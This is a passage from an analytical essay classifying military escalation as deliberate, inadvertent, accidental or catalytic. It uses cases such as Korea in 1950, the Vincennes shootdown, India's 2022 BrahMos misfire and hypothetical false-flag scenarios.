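American records from the time support the view that the 38th parallel was a threshold for China. A telegram of 29 September in the files of the US State Department (1950) passed on a report from the Dutch representative in Beijing that China was considering armed intervention if US forces crossed the parallel. It added that an Indian ambassador had told the Dutch much the same on 20 September. On 3 October the Chinese premier and foreign minister, Zhou Enlai, summoned K. M. Panikkar, the Indian ambassador in Beijing. Two days later, *The Acting Secretary of State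 to Certain Diplomatic and Consular Offices* (Webb, 1950) informed American embassies that Zhou had said China would send troops if American forces crossed the parallel, but not if only South Koreans did. South Korean troops had already crossed on 1 October, so the nationality of the soldiers mattered to Beijing as well as the line.

Mao's messages are harder to interpret. In one that reached Moscow on 3 October, available from the Wilson Center, he told Stalin that China had planned to send several divisions once the enemy advanced north of the parallel, but had reconsidered. The Moscow Times' *Archives Show Stalin Urged Mao to Risk World War* contrasts this Russian version with a Chinese document from the same period, in which Mao says China has decided to send troops. On 13 October the Soviet ambassador, Roshchin (1950), in *Ciphered Telegram, Roshchin to Filippov (Stalin)*, reported Mao's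 view that American troops on the Chinese border would constantly threaten China's northeast. Some historians doubt that Mao's decision depended on the crossing of any line and argue that he cared more about the security of his regime and the chances of victory.

The evidence suggests that China drew its line at the 38th parallel, but it does not show that crossing it made war automatic. The Chinese government seems to have hesitated even after American troops were in North Korea. Chinese troops began to enter Korea in mid-October, when most of the UN force was still well short of the Yalu.

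### The commander who did not believe the warning

RAND says Beijing tried to communicate its intention to enter the war, but "too subtly". That is hard to reconcile with Zhou's message to Panikkar, in which he named the line and said what China would do if American troops crossed it. The message reached the State Department by the morning of 3 October, when there was still time to reconsider because American troops were waiting south of the parallel for UN authorisation.

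*(Mis)interpreting Threats* (Ovodenko, 2007) uses American archives to trace why the warnings did not change the policy. Earlier signals had pointed to different thresholds. In early September the US consul general in Hong Kong reported Zhou's warning that China would fight if UN forces approached the Yalu, and later that month the Chinese chief of staff complained about American air attacks on China. Many State Department officials distrusted Panikkar, and the American ambassador in Moscow called Zhou's message a "ploy". Secretary of State Dean Acheson believed he and Truman had tried to reassure Beijing, and thought a Chinese attack would be "sheer madness".

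A leader may be told about a threshold but not recognise it because he thinks the opponent is bluffing. Thresholds exist in the minds of the participants, so if the opponent is bluffing, there is no threshold to cross. A leader who is convinced of this believes his act will not escalate the conflict. If he is wrong, the escalation is inadvertent, even if many people warned him.

The case is different if he thinks the warning is probably, but not certainly, a bluff. He then recognises that his act may cross a threshold, which is enough to make the escalation deliberate. He has accepted the risk that the enemy will enter the war.

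Officials in Washington disagreed about how seriously to take Zhou's threats. On 3 October U. Alexis Johnson of the State Department wrote that they were probably a bluff, but perhaps not entirely. He recommended sending only South Korean forces north, which would have respected the line Zhou had drawn. The department's Office of Chinese Affairs, which like Johnson did not make the decision, warned that the threat "cannot safely be regarded as a bluff".

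Those who did make it thought that China would probably stay out. But Ovodenko also found that Truman, Acheson and Defense Secretary George Marshall had agreed that MacArthur should go north only if neither China nor the Soviet Union had intervened or was expected to. The orders included contingency plans in case China entered the war, which suggests that the leaders considered Chinese intervention possible.

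Korea is therefore a weaker example of inadvertent escalation than RAND suggests. Anyone who was certain that China was bluffing made an inadvertent error, but the president and his senior advisers seem to have recognised that it might not be bluffing and taken the risk. That does not mean they wanted or expected war with China.

The word "may" should cover only possibilities that the leader actually weighed when he made the decision. Otherwise it could turn every mistake into deliberate escalation, because a careful leader will admit some tiny chance of almost anything. By this test, Chinese intervention counts, but the Serb reaction to the Tomahawks does not, because the planners never considered it.

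### The commander who never asked

According to RAND, Bethmann-Hollweg, by contrast, gave the order without knowing what the army's plan required, rather than after rejecting a warning about Belgium. It is reasonable to call him negligent, because a chancellor who wants to keep Britain out of a war ought to find out where his own troops will march.

Escalation remains inadvertent even if the decision-maker was negligent in failing to recognise the risk. Suppose a general orders a strike on a radar that he believes serves only the enemy's air defences. His headquarters has a report that the radar also gives warning of nuclear attack, but he has not read it or asked what else the radar does. He should have known that the strike might cross a threshold, but any resulting escalation is inadvertent because the classification depends on what he actually recognised.

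If escalation counted as deliberate whenever the actor should have known that an action would cross a threshold, few cases would count as inadvertent. In hindsight, somebody could usually have found out, as the German army could have in 1914. This definition would also obscure how to prevent such escalation. Threats of retaliation will not stop a general who doesn't know he is about to cross a threshold, but an intelligence officer might stop him by telling him about it.

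Leaders can be to blame for inadvertent escalation, so the distinction does not reward them for staying ignorant. A general who never asks about the radar may deserve more blame than one who studies the risk carefully and accepts it for a good reason, although only the second has escalated deliberately.

If the general suspects that the radar has a second function and tells his staff not to look into it so that he can later deny knowing, the escalation is deliberate. He has already recognised that the strike may cross a threshold.

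At the other extreme, some inadvertent escalation involves no negligence. RAND notes that sometimes nobody on either side realises that an action is escalatory until someone carries it out. A leader could then consult every available expert, and even the enemy, and still misjudge the action.

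## Accidental escalation

Accidental escalation results from an event that commanders never ordered, or from a weapon hitting something they did not mean to hit. RAND traces it to "events that were not intended in the first place". In inadvertent escalation, by contrast, a general might bomb a radar without finding out what else it does, but the strike is the one he ordered.

Suppose one of the Tomahawks that NATO's planners aimed at Bosnia had gone off course and hit a town in Serbia. The strike could have escalated the war even if the planners had understood every Serbian threshold perfectly. A better guidance system might have prevented the strike.

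An accident counts as accidental escalation only if it crosses a threshold. RAND cites Scott Sagan, who documented accidents involving American nuclear forces during the Cold War. Some might have escalated a crisis if one had been under way, but none got out of control.

### Three kinds of accident

In a malfunction, equipment does something its operators did not tell it to do, as when a navigation system fails and a bomber drops its bombs on the wrong city. Operator error is a mistake by someone trying to do their job, such as misreading a map, skipping a safety check or mistaking one aircraft for another.

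Escalation can be accidental even when a subordinate does exactly what he means to do, if his leaders did not want it done. RAND describes two ways this can happen. The subordinate may not know what his leaders want, because nobody gave the order clearly or because he never properly received it. He may also know what they want and disregard it.

Sometimes nobody can tell which kind of accident took place. On 19 April 1775, British troops and colonial militia faced each other on the village green at Lexington, Massachusetts, and someone fired. The fighting that followed began the American Revolutionary War. Nobody knows who fired, so the cause could have been a faulty musket, a nervous soldier or a man who wanted a battle. RAND can still call the shot accidental escalation because neither commander ordered it.

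### Whose intention counts

If the man at Lexington did want a battle, he intended the shot and presumably knew it would cross a threshold, which sounds like deliberate escalation. It counts as accidental only because the classification is based on his commander's intent rather than his own.

A battery commander on a disputed border who thinks his government is too timid might shell an enemy outpost in the hope of starting a war, even though the government had ordered him to hold his fire and learns of the shelling only from the news. This escalation would be deliberate if classified by the officer's intention, but accidental if classified by the government's.

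The classification depends on the intention of whoever had the authority to order the act. If an officer deliberately orders shelling without that authority, and his government did not intend it, his country has escalated accidentally.

One reason for this rule is that the enemy needs to know whether the government chose to widen the conflict or lost control of a battery. Threats may deter a government from ordering an attack, but this government had already forbidden one. They might still persuade it to supervise its officers more closely. The rule also makes descriptions fairer, since without it every mutiny would count as the policy of the government that the mutineers defied.

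Under the rule, the category depends on who has the authority to decide, and a government can delegate that authority. Suppose it had told the same officer that he could shell any outpost whenever he judged an attack to be coming. If he does so knowing that he may cross a threshold, he has escalated deliberately, because he is now the decision-maker. The ministers who gave him that freedom did not intend this particular bombardment, but if they recognised that something like it might happen, they accepted the risk. Anyone who calls a step intended or unintended therefore needs to specify whose intention they mean.

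If an officer opens fire because he misread his orders and thought he had permission, the step is still accidental, since his belief did not give him authority. It is not accidental if a minister had hinted that he would not mind some disobedience, because the minister recognised what might happen and accepted it, whatever he says afterwards.

RAND calls the abuse of Iraqi prisoners at Abu Ghraib in 2003 the most significant accidental escalation in recent American operations, because it increased hostility and resistance to US forces. The people who abused the prisoners acted on purpose, so the label is correct only if their leaders neither ordered nor knowingly tolerated the abuse.

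The other example comes from the Cuban missile crisis, when American forces followed standard procedures that national leaders did not know about. The officers were neither careless nor disobedient, yet RAND counts these operations as possible routes to accidental escalation. It classifies Bethmann-Hollweg's mobilisation order in 1914 as inadvertent, although he also did not know what his army would do. The two judgments are consistent if the classification depends on who started the operation. The chancellor gave the order that sent troops into Belgium, whereas the procedures of 1962 could cause an incident without a specific order from the president.

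Whether escalation is accidental depends on what the person with authority meant to happen, regardless of what carried out the step or whether it was intended at that level. The same test applies to a broken switch and to an officer who deliberately disobeys orders.

### A missile fired into Pakistan

On 9 March 2022 India accidentally fired a BrahMos supersonic cruise missile into Pakistan. The missile landed about 125 kilometres inside the country and damaged a wall in a residential area, according to DW's *India fires officers for Pakistan missile mishap* (2022). Nobody was reported hurt.

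India's Defence Ministry first said, on 11 March, that a "technical malfunction" during routine maintenance had led to the firing. The next day Pakistan's Press Information Department (2022), in *Indian Official Acceptance of Accidental Firing of Missile*, questioned India's safeguards against "accidental or unauthorized launch", which raised the possibility that someone had fired the missile on purpose. The Indian news site The Wire noticed that India's defence minister, Rajnath Singh, did not mention a malfunction when he spoke in parliament on 15 March.

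In August the Indian Air Force announced that a court of inquiry had blamed the firing on three officers who had deviated from standard procedures. The government dismissed them. Because the air force insisted that the firing was accidental, the Pakistani newspaper Dawn (2022) inferred that the officers had not broken the procedures deliberately. More detail emerged in March 2024. Editorji's *IAF reveals what led to accidental BrahMos missile firing towards Pakistan* (2024) reports that the air force told the Delhi High Court that the missile's combat connectors had remained attached to a junction box.

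The two Indian explanations may be at least partly compatible. The Quint's *BrahMos 'Misfire'* asked whether the malfunction and the breach of procedure were connected, and a launch caused by a connector left attached could involve both. It matters more that the Indian authorities supplied the account of what happened inside the unit, and they had reason to prefer a mistake by three officers to a rogue launch. Pakistan could track the missile but not observe anyone's intention. Under any of these explanations, the launch was an accident if nobody with authority had ordered it.

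The accident does not appear to have escalated the conflict. Pakistan called it a "flagrant violation" of its airspace but did not fire back. Kimball (2022) notes in *India Accidentally Fires Missile Into Pakistan* that the missile was unarmed, hit neither a military target nor civilians, and arrived during relative calm between the two countries. The same mistake might have crossed a threshold if the missile had struck a barracks during a border crisis.

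A lawyer for the Indian government later told the Delhi High Court that the misfire "could have led to a situation of war", according to The Wire's *Misfired BrahMos Which Landed in Pakistan Could Have Led to Warlike Situation*. This is weak evidence about Pakistan's thresholds, because the Indian government had dismissed officers over the misfire and so had an interest in stressing how serious it was.

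### The Vincennes and Iran Air 655

The crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes, unlike the Indian officers, meant to fire. On 3 July 1988 they shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus flying from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai. They had mistaken it for an F-14 fighter, and 290 people died, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*.

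The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) includes an endorsement by Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, that explains how the mistake developed. The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats at close range when the airliner took off from an airfield used by both military and civilian aircraft. A crew member detected a type of transponder signal that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s and announced that the aircraft was an F-14. The airliner was not sending that signal. Crowe thought the equipment might have picked it up from another aircraft, because an operator had to adjust its range by hand to keep following a moving target.

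A sailor also checked the published timetable for the flight but missed it. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* attributes this partly to the dark room, a time zone difference and the flight's late departure.

The aircraft kept approaching and did not answer the ship's warnings. A crewman then reported that it was losing altitude, although it was climbing. Within 20 to 30 seconds of the first such report, Captain Will Rogers decided to fire. He had known of the possible threat for less than five minutes.

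Crowe's description of the shootdown as a "tragic and regrettable accident" does not settle how to classify it. He was arguing that nobody aboard the ship was culpable, and inadvertent escalation can be blameless too. He also had a stake in the matter. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reports that he had initially described the airliner as diving and outside its normal air corridor. The investigating officer, Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that it was climbing and inside the corridor.

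One can reasonably argue that any escalation was inadvertent. Rogers had the authority to fire, he decided to fire, and his missiles hit the aircraft he had chosen. According to Crowe, the ship's Aegis combat system performed as designed, and nobody had ever advertised it as able to identify an aircraft's type, which was a matter for human judgment. Rogers intended the act but overlooked what made it serious, which sounds very much like inadvertent escalation.

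The opposing argument is that Rogers intended to shoot down an attacking aircraft, not an airliner. If the shootdown crossed a threshold because it killed civilian passengers, then he did not intend the event that crossed it. RAND takes this view of misidentification in general, listing an attack on a wrongly identified target among its examples of accidents.

RAND's classification is better because Rogers's mistake was failing to recognize that the aircraft was an airliner. He already understood how Iranians would feel about the destruction of one. NATO's planners in Bosnia, by contrast, knew what their target was but did not understand how others would react to an attack on it.

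The boundary is less clear for the general and the radar he targets. He does not know everything the radar does, whereas Rogers mistook one object for another. But a critic could say that the general mistook a nuclear warning radar for an ordinary one, which would sound like an accident. How one classifies some cases near this boundary will depend on how one describes the target.

Crowe's defence of the captain also suggests a third answer. He argued that the mistaken F-14 label had probably made little difference, because without it the aircraft would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile" and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way. One officer had suggested that it might be a commercial flight. If Rogers also thought it might be, and fired because waiting seemed more dangerous, he accepted the risk of destroying an airliner. If he was sure that he faced a fighter, the airliner's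 destruction was an accident.

The question also applies to his superiors. After an earlier attack on another American ship, the USS Stark, commanders in the Gulf received revised rules making clear that they did not have to wait to be shot at. The United States also warned all countries with aircraft in the region that an aircraft that failed to respond to requests for identification could be at risk from American defensive measures. The officials who issued the warning must have considered that a ship might fire on an aircraft that had merely failed to answer. They did not intend to destroy Flight 655, but they had accepted at least part of the risk.

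### Accidents and decisions

Rogers's mistake led him to give an order to fire, and that order caused the disaster. Schelling had made a similar point about nuclear war in *Meteors, Mischief, and War*. After discussing several novels in which false alarms, stray weapons or a scheming general start a war, he wrote that "accidents do not cause war. Decisions cause war. Accidents can trigger decisions". He wanted governments both to prevent accidents and to constrain the decisions that might follow them.

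His reasoning starts with a false alarm, such as a meteor that looks like a missile on a radar screen. The alarm can lead to war only if someone concludes that an attack may be coming and orders a strike. That person is likely to do so only if he sees a great advantage in striking first, because otherwise he can wait for better evidence. If his forces can survive a surprise attack, he is under less pressure to hurry. The enemy, knowing this, has less reason to fear a hasty attack and can wait too.

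Schelling therefore regarded accidental war as part of the problem of deterrence. Even a frightened and badly informed opponent must believe that starting a war would be worse than waiting. As in Posen's scenario, more threats may not create that belief.

He therefore distinguished forces prone to accidents from forces prone to accidental war. Keeping bombers constantly in the air might cause more accidents than keeping them on the ground, but it might also make war less likely, since a country with some of its bombers safely airborne does not have to respond at once to an ambiguous warning.

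He also thought that a government should tell its rival promptly about an accident and ask it not to act until the facts were clear. India did badly by that standard in 2022. Kimball points out that it took 48 hours to confirm officially that it had fired the missile.

Lin-Greenberg (2024), in *Wars are not accidents*, similarly argues that few conflicts have begun without policymakers' authorisation and that leaders often hold back after a provocative incident. His examples include American policymakers' decision not to retaliate after Soviet troops shot down a U-2 over Cuba in 1962.

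Escalation can be accidental even if wars need decisions, because the category describes a single step, whereas Schelling and Lin-Greenberg are writing about how wars begin, which usually involves a chain of steps. The shooting down of the U-2 was a step that Moscow had not authorised, and it was still accidental even though American restraint prevented a further step in response. In 1940, by contrast, British leaders answered the accidental bombing of London with a raid on Berlin, and the escalation continued.

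An accident can be a cause of war even if the war also required a decision. If a government would not have attacked without a false alarm, both the alarm and the decision helped cause the war. This is consistent with Schelling's statement that accidents can trigger decisions.

The Gulf of Tonkin incident of August 1964 shows why it helps to consider each step of an escalation separately. The crews of two American destroyers spent hours defending against North Vietnamese attacks that never took place, and the United States responded with air strikes on North Vietnamese naval facilities. RAND says the episode could be added to its list of significant or potentially significant cases of accidental escalation. That description fits the sailors' error, but the air strikes were deliberate. American leaders hit the targets they intended to hit and almost certainly knew that bombing North Vietnam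 might cross a threshold. Unlike Rogers, who misidentified his target, they were wrong about their reason for attacking.

### When the response is automatic

Schelling assumes that someone decides how to respond after the accident. Suppose instead that a government connects its warning radar directly to its missiles, so that they launch whenever the radar signals an attack. If a flock of seagulls triggers a false signal, the accident leads to an act of war without anyone making a decision in between.

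One could still say that a decision caused the war, since officials chose to connect the radar to the missiles. But they made that choice before the seagulls caused the false alarm, perhaps years before, with only a general idea of the errors the system might make. The decision-maker in Schelling's account, by contrast, has evidence in front of him and can wait for more.

The remedies also change. Forces that can survive an attack give a leader time to think, and a message from the enemy gives him something to consider, but neither will stop a missile that launches on a radar signal unless the designers provided for a delay or a way to cancel the launch. Leaders cannot show the restraint that Lin-Greenberg describes if the system launches before they can decide.

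Schelling saw why a government might be tempted to automate its response to an attack. A force that depends on a few minutes' warning is useless if the person in charge hesitates, and he might be "too indecisive, or too wise" to act as fast as a computer. An automatic response would prevent that delay in a real attack, but it would also remove the chance that he holds back during a false alarm.

In intermediate cases, a person makes the decision but has little opportunity to question it. Rogers could have held his fire, but he had only a few minutes and no time to check the reports he depended on, and Crowe believed that Rogers had no other prudent or responsible course. A human decision made under those conditions protects much less against an accident than one made by a leader who can wait.

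## Catalytic escalation

A third party may cause a false alarm on purpose, hoping that whoever believes it will attack someone else. According to Wohlstetter's compendium, Kahn warned in *Thinking About the Unthinkable* (1962) that the spread of nuclear weapons to small nations would increase the danger of such "arranged accidents" as well as real ones. The same book listed catalytic war, which a third party starts, as a category separate from accident, miscalculation and calculated attack. Catalytic escalation is a broader term because it need not involve nuclear weapons or start a war.

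### The small power's calculation

The term "catalytic" comes from chemistry, where a catalyst speeds up a reaction without being changed itself. Hayes (2018), in *Non-State Terrorism and Inadvertent Nuclear War*, writes that American strategists in the 1950s feared that a small nuclear power might start a war between the United States and the Soviet Union. They had China in mind, although China did not test a nuclear weapon until 1964. In Hayes's account of Kahn's argument, the instigator would end the war as the least damaged country and would gain relative power because the two superpowers had wrecked each other.

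Kobe (1962), in *A theory of catalytic war*, tried to model the problem mathematically. Hayes reports that Kobe drew up matrices for each country covering suspicion, retaliation, destruction, casualties and the utility of a catalytic war. An instigator has to consider all of these, because the plan fails if the victim does not suspect the country the instigator wants blamed, or suspects it but does nothing.

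A much simpler calculation, with invented numbers, shows how the answers combine. Suppose country C secretly explodes a bomb in country A, hoping that A will attack country B. C estimates a 40% chance that A blames B, a 30% chance that A traces the bomb to C, and a 30% chance that A cannot tell and does nothing. Even if A blames B, it goes to war only one time in four. The chance of the war C wants is therefore 0.4 × 0.25, or 10%. If G is what C gains from that war and L is what it loses by being caught, the plan is worth trying only if

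0.1 G > 0.3 L,

so the gain must be more than three times the loss. If the loss is the destruction of C by a superpower, it is hard to think of a gain that large.

By the time China was testing its own nuclear weapons, Hayes says, both superpowers could retaliate overwhelmingly against any country that tried to set them fighting, which is roughly why the fear of catalytic war faded. He thinks the fear also reflected a dismissive American view of the rationality of leaders who faced a much stronger enemy. Still, the fear left both superpowers with a reason to stop nuclear weapons from spreading.

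Johnson (2021), in *'Catalytic nuclear war' in the age of artificial intelligence & autonomy*, notes that many people consider the idea unworkable. In an essay based on that article, for the Modern War Institute at West Point, he mentions a further reason for doubt, that a terrorist group is unlikely to obtain a nuclear weapon, and points out that no catalytic nuclear war has ever happened. Schelling's point about secure forces suggests another obstacle, because a government whose forces are secure has time to "check on the origin of accidents or mischief". It might also notice that a single bomb looks nothing like a superpower's opening strike, which would presumably aim to destroy as many of its weapons as possible at once.

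Johnson thinks computer networks and artificial intelligence have made catalytic escalation more plausible, because an instigator who can interfere with a warning system or spread convincing false information does not need a bomb. In the example above, if C could reduce its chance of exposure from 30% to 2% with the other odds unchanged, the gain would need to be only a fifth of the loss to justify the attempt. The loss would probably be smaller too, since few governments would destroy a country for hacking them. But A is also less likely to go to war over a hacked network than over a bomb, so the one-in-four figure might be much lower. Johnson's case rests largely on fictional scenarios, which show how such a war could start but not how likely it is.

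### How a false flag works

In Lin's example, C attacks A and disguises the attack as B's. This is a false-flag operation, a term from the old naval trick of flying another country's colours. When A retaliates, B believes A has attacked it without provocation.

Suppose A and B are quarrelling over a dam. C breaks into A's electricity network, blacks out a city for a night and leaves behind the kind of code A's analysts associate with B. A's government responds by disabling B's railway signals. B's ministers know that B did not attack A's network, so they conclude that A has started using force to win the quarrel, and they begin to plan a reply.

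C's forgery may not have to be very good if C chooses two countries with a bad enough relationship. Lin describes a Nation Blue that wrongly believes Nation Red has attacked its computers. Blue is right that it is under attack, since hackers probe the networks of most nations all the time, but it has little hard evidence of who is responsible, so it relies on what it already thinks of Red. Blue will easily find evidence against Red, and if Red is technically advanced, Blue can attribute a lack of evidence to Red's skill at hiding it.

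In some of Johnson's scenarios, the third party uses disinformation rather than an attack. In one, it floods social media with false satellite images that seem to show a state moving its mobile nuclear launchers, and the state's rival, unable to check them in time, strikes first. In another, a government hires hackers to plant a fake video of a rival's commanders planning an attack. Faking a picture may not cross any threshold, so the first step of escalation would be the strike by the country that believed it.

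A false news story drew a nuclear threat in 2016. The website AWD News reported that Israel had threatened Pakistan with nuclear weapons if it interfered in Syria. Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Muhammad Asif, warned Israel on Twitter that Pakistan was a nuclear power too. The Israeli defence ministry said the report was fictitious, and the exchange ended there. Both governments had time to correct the mistake, which they might not have had during a war.

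### When both sides are deceived

Johnson also describes a "double-sided catalytic attack", in which C strikes both A and B and convinces each that the other did it.

In Lin's version, B has no grievance until A retaliates. B can deny the original attack and ask A why it is retaliating, and A might listen. In the double-sided variant, A and B have both been attacked, and each is likely to think the other's denial is a lie. When A retaliates, B thinks A has attacked it twice. Johnson thinks the danger is greater when governments have little time, particularly if one of them has a policy of launch on warning, which means firing its missiles when its sensors report an attack, before anything has landed.

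The variant is harder to carry out because C has to deceive two governments, and either deception may fail. If A and B share information, they will find that both were attacked at about the same time. Each knows that it did not attack the other, so each has a strong reason to suspect a third party if it believes the other's account. The variant would probably work best when A and B have stopped communicating.

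### Whether the third party is necessary

On 31 August 1939, SS men posing as Poles seized a German radio station at Gleiwitz. Germany used the incident as a pretext for invading Poland the next day. The invasion was deliberate rather than catalytic escalation, because Germany staged the false-flag attack itself and there was no third party.

The novel *Red Alert*, which Schelling admired, is harder to classify. An American general believes war with the Soviet Union is inevitable and that his country will lose unless it strikes first, so he tries to commit it to an attack its leaders have not chosen. He sets two powers against each other, as a third party might, but he is an officer of one of them acting without authority, so the attack is accidental escalation by the United States. An intelligence service that faked an enemy attack without its government's knowledge would also be causing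 accidental escalation. To count as a third party, an actor therefore has to be outside both sides' chains of command.

### Whether it must intend the conflict

Hayes describes a third party that sets out to cause a war. Lin writes that in catalytic escalation a third party "succeeds in provoking" two others, which also suggests that the provocation is deliberate.

A third party can also start a conflict between two states without planning to. *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation* considers a confrontation in which state A blames its opponent, B, for a cyber operation that a third party carried out. The third party might regard its operation as fairly harmless if, for instance, it was spying on A's warning network with no thought of B. In Nevil Shute's novel *On the Beach*, as Schelling summarises it, Cairo bombs Washington and the Americans retaliate against Russia, which could happen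 whether or not Cairo wanted a war between the superpowers.

The third party's motive makes no difference to A and B, because A retaliates against the wrong country whether or not the third party meant to provoke it. Both cases can reasonably be called catalytic, as can one in which a machine provokes A unintentionally. But anyone trying to prevent the escalation needs to know the motive. Threats may deter a country that wants to start a war between two others, but not one that does not realise its actions could start one.

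If catalytic escalation does not require intent, the category needs some other limit, or it would cover every conflict in which a third country played a part. A sensible limit is that one of the two parties must be responding to something the third country did or fabricated. A war between A and B over the territory of a collapsing neighbour would then not count, because the neighbour did not provoke them.

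### Whether it must stay hidden

The fear of catalytic war usually involves a secret, because an instigator whom everyone can identify is likely to be punished. Yet Wohlstetter's summary of Kahn's categories gives the First World War as an example, and in 1914 nobody had to guess that Austria-Hungary had attacked Serbia. Their quarrel drew in Russia and Germany through alliances and mobilisation plans that were largely known. (It is an awkward example in another way, since Serbia suffered terribly and Austria-Hungary ceased to exist, whereas a catalyst is supposed to come out of the reaction intact.)

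Johnson's essay mentions the 2019 crisis between India and Pakistan, a more recent case of open provocation. In February of that year, the militant group Jaish-e-Mohammed claimed responsibility for a bombing that killed about forty Indian paramilitary police in Kashmir. India bombed what it said was a training camp inside Pakistan because it blamed Pakistan for sheltering the group. If Pakistan's government had no part in the bombing, this was catalytic escalation by a third party that acted openly. If Pakistani officials had ordered it, the group was Pakistan's instrument and there was no third party. The classification therefore depends heavily on the two governments' accounts of the group's connections.

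Concealment is therefore not necessary, although it helps the instigator. It turns the victim's anger towards someone else and makes punishment less likely.

### Iraq's missiles and Israel

In January and February 1991, Iraq fired about forty Scud missiles at Israel, which was not taking part in the war over Kuwait. Iraq hoped Israel would retaliate. Egypt, Syria and other Arab states had joined the American-led coalition against Iraq, and they might have left it if staying meant fighting on Israel's side. The United States urged Israel to hold back and sent Patriot missiles to help defend it. Israel did not retaliate, and the coalition held together.

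Iraq's Scud attacks on Israel were not catalytic escalation, because Iraq was trying to draw Israel into a fight with Iraq itself. In catalytic escalation, a third party provokes two others to fight each other. Iraq made no secret of having fired the missiles, but that alone would not rule out catalytic escalation. RAND correctly discusses the attacks as deliberate escalation.

An Israeli response might still have led to catalytic escalation. The direct route from Israel to Iraq crossed Jordan. If Jordan had fired on Israeli aircraft flying that route, Iraq would have been the third party whose actions led the two countries to fight, though it would have acted openly. A political break between the United States and its Arab allies would not have counted as catalytic escalation, even if it helped Iraq, because a coalition can break up without its members fighting each other.

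Because Israel held back, there was no such chain to classify. Catalytic escalation is unusual among the four categories because Lin's definition requires the third party to succeed. Iraq's missile attacks were deliberate escalation whether or not they achieved anything, but a provocation that nobody answers is only an attempt at catalytic escalation.

### Narang's catalytic posture

The political scientist Vipin Narang uses "catalytic" in a different sense in *Nuclear Strategy in the Modern Era* (2014). A state with a catalytic nuclear posture has a small or unacknowledged nuclear capability and a powerful patron, usually the United States. In a crisis, it hints that it may reveal or use its weapons unless the patron comes to its aid. Narang's examples are Israel, Pakistan and South Africa at earlier stages of their nuclear programmes.

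A state that adopts a catalytic posture is already in the conflict, and it wants its patron to know who is applying the pressure. It also wants the patron's help, which may or may not involve fighting. If the patron sends diplomats who persuade both sides to withdraw, the posture has worked and the conflict has become less intense.

The two meanings of "catalytic" can overlap. If a client draws in its patron, and the client's enemy fires on the warships the patron sends, the resulting clash would be catalytic escalation. The posture itself, however, is a plan to use nuclear weapons as leverage over the patron.

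### Where the category belongs

Because "catalytic" describes who provoked the conflict, the people involved may have any of several states of mind.

In the case of the dam, C escalates deliberately if it knows that blacking out a city will cross a threshold for A. A's retaliation is harder to classify. A meant to disable B's railway signals and did so. If it recognised that this would or might be a new stage in its conflict with B, it escalated deliberately. Its false belief that B caused the blackout does not change that, as with the American air strikes after the Gulf of Tonkin incident. But A may think that B has already crossed a threshold and that A is only responding in kind, while B, which has done nothing, regards the retaliation as the first attack. If A never considered that B might be innocent, it did not recognise the threshold it crossed, and its escalation was inadvertent.

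Writers classify catalytic escalation in at least three ways. Lin lists it as a fourth type, alongside deliberate, inadvertent and accidental escalation. Johnson's West Point essay discusses preventing "catalytic nuclear escalation—and accidental escalation more broadly", which makes it a form of accidental escalation. *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation* treats a misattributed operation by a third party as a path to inadvertent escalation.

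Catalytic escalation does not meet the definition of an accident, because A's leaders intend to retaliate even if a false signal prompts them to do so. "Accidental" is also a strange word for a war that C planned. There is still a case for using it, since neither A nor B wanted to start a war with the other, and if C feeds false signals into A's warning system, A's officers see the same thing on their screens as they would after a malfunction. Many of the same precautions also help. Johnson recommends protecting nuclear systems against cyberattack, adding backups, improving launch procedures and authentication codes, and training personnel. Schelling likewise discussed third-party mischief together with false alarms as a possible cause of accidental war.

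A's retaliation is inadvertent escalation if A thinks it is only responding in kind, but not if A knows it is escalating and thinks its rival deserves it. The whole chain of events can also be called inadvertent in Posen's broader sense, which Hayes uses when he counts nuclear terrorism among the possible triggers of inadvertent nuclear war.

Johnson (2023), in *Nuclear Brinkmanship in AI-Enabled Warfare*, instead classifies accidental, inadvertent and catalytic escalation as three kinds of unintentional escalation. This avoids treating a planned provocation as an accident, but "unintentional" describes only the two sides that the third party has tricked, since the third party usually intends the escalation.

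The best argument for Lin's list is practical, since only the catalytic category includes C. An analyst who recorded A's retaliation only as deliberate would look for ways to deter A, but deterring C or helping A identify its attacker might be more useful. Lin also says that several mechanisms may operate at the same time, so his four types need not exclude one another.

Lin's list describes ways in which a conflict can grow, but its four categories do not work for classifying individual steps. It makes more sense to apply "catalytic" to the whole chain that C set off, and to classify each step by what the person who ordered it intended and recognised. If A later discovers that B was innocent, A's retaliation does not become an accident, but the discovery gives A a reason to apologise and stop.

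## Telling the four apart, and cases that fit more than one

Before A can apologise to B for retaliating, somebody has to work out what kind of mistake A made. The way to start is to pick one step out of the chain and name its decision-maker. The definitions then reduce to three questions, best asked in this order:

1. Did the decision-maker intend the act?
2. Did the decision-maker recognise that it would or might cross a threshold?
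3. Did a third party provoke it?

The answers about intention and recognition can combine in four ways.

| | Recognised that it would or might cross a threshold | Did not recognise this |
|---|---|---|
| **Intended the act** | Deliberate escalation (Germany's submarine campaign in the First World War) | Inadvertent escalation (NATO's Tomahawk strike in Bosnia) |
| **Did not intend the act** | Accepted risk (an unauthorised shot from a fleet sent out to create danger) | Accidental escalation (a lost bomber crew hits the wrong city) |

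The standard categories have no name for accepted risk. An analyst using only those categories would probably call the unauthorised shot an accident and overlook the leader's decision to send the ships despite knowing it might happen.

When nobody intended the act, recognition requires that the decision-maker foresaw both the event and its importance. A general who tests missiles near a border may accept that one in a hundred will land on the far side, because he believes there is only desert there. If one destroys a shrine he has never heard of, the escalation is accidental, because he foresaw that a missile might stray but not that it might cross a threshold.

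Whether someone intended an act can depend on how the act is described. One test is to imagine asking a commander, just before he gives an order, what it will do. Captain Rogers of the Vincennes would have said that his order would destroy an attacking fighter, which was false. A general who orders the bombing of a radar without learning that it also gives warning of nuclear attack would say that he was destroying an air-defence radar, which is true but incomplete. A false answer suggests an accident, and an incomplete one suggests inadvertent escalation. The test will not settle every case, because the general might also have said that the radar had no other use, which would make his answer false.

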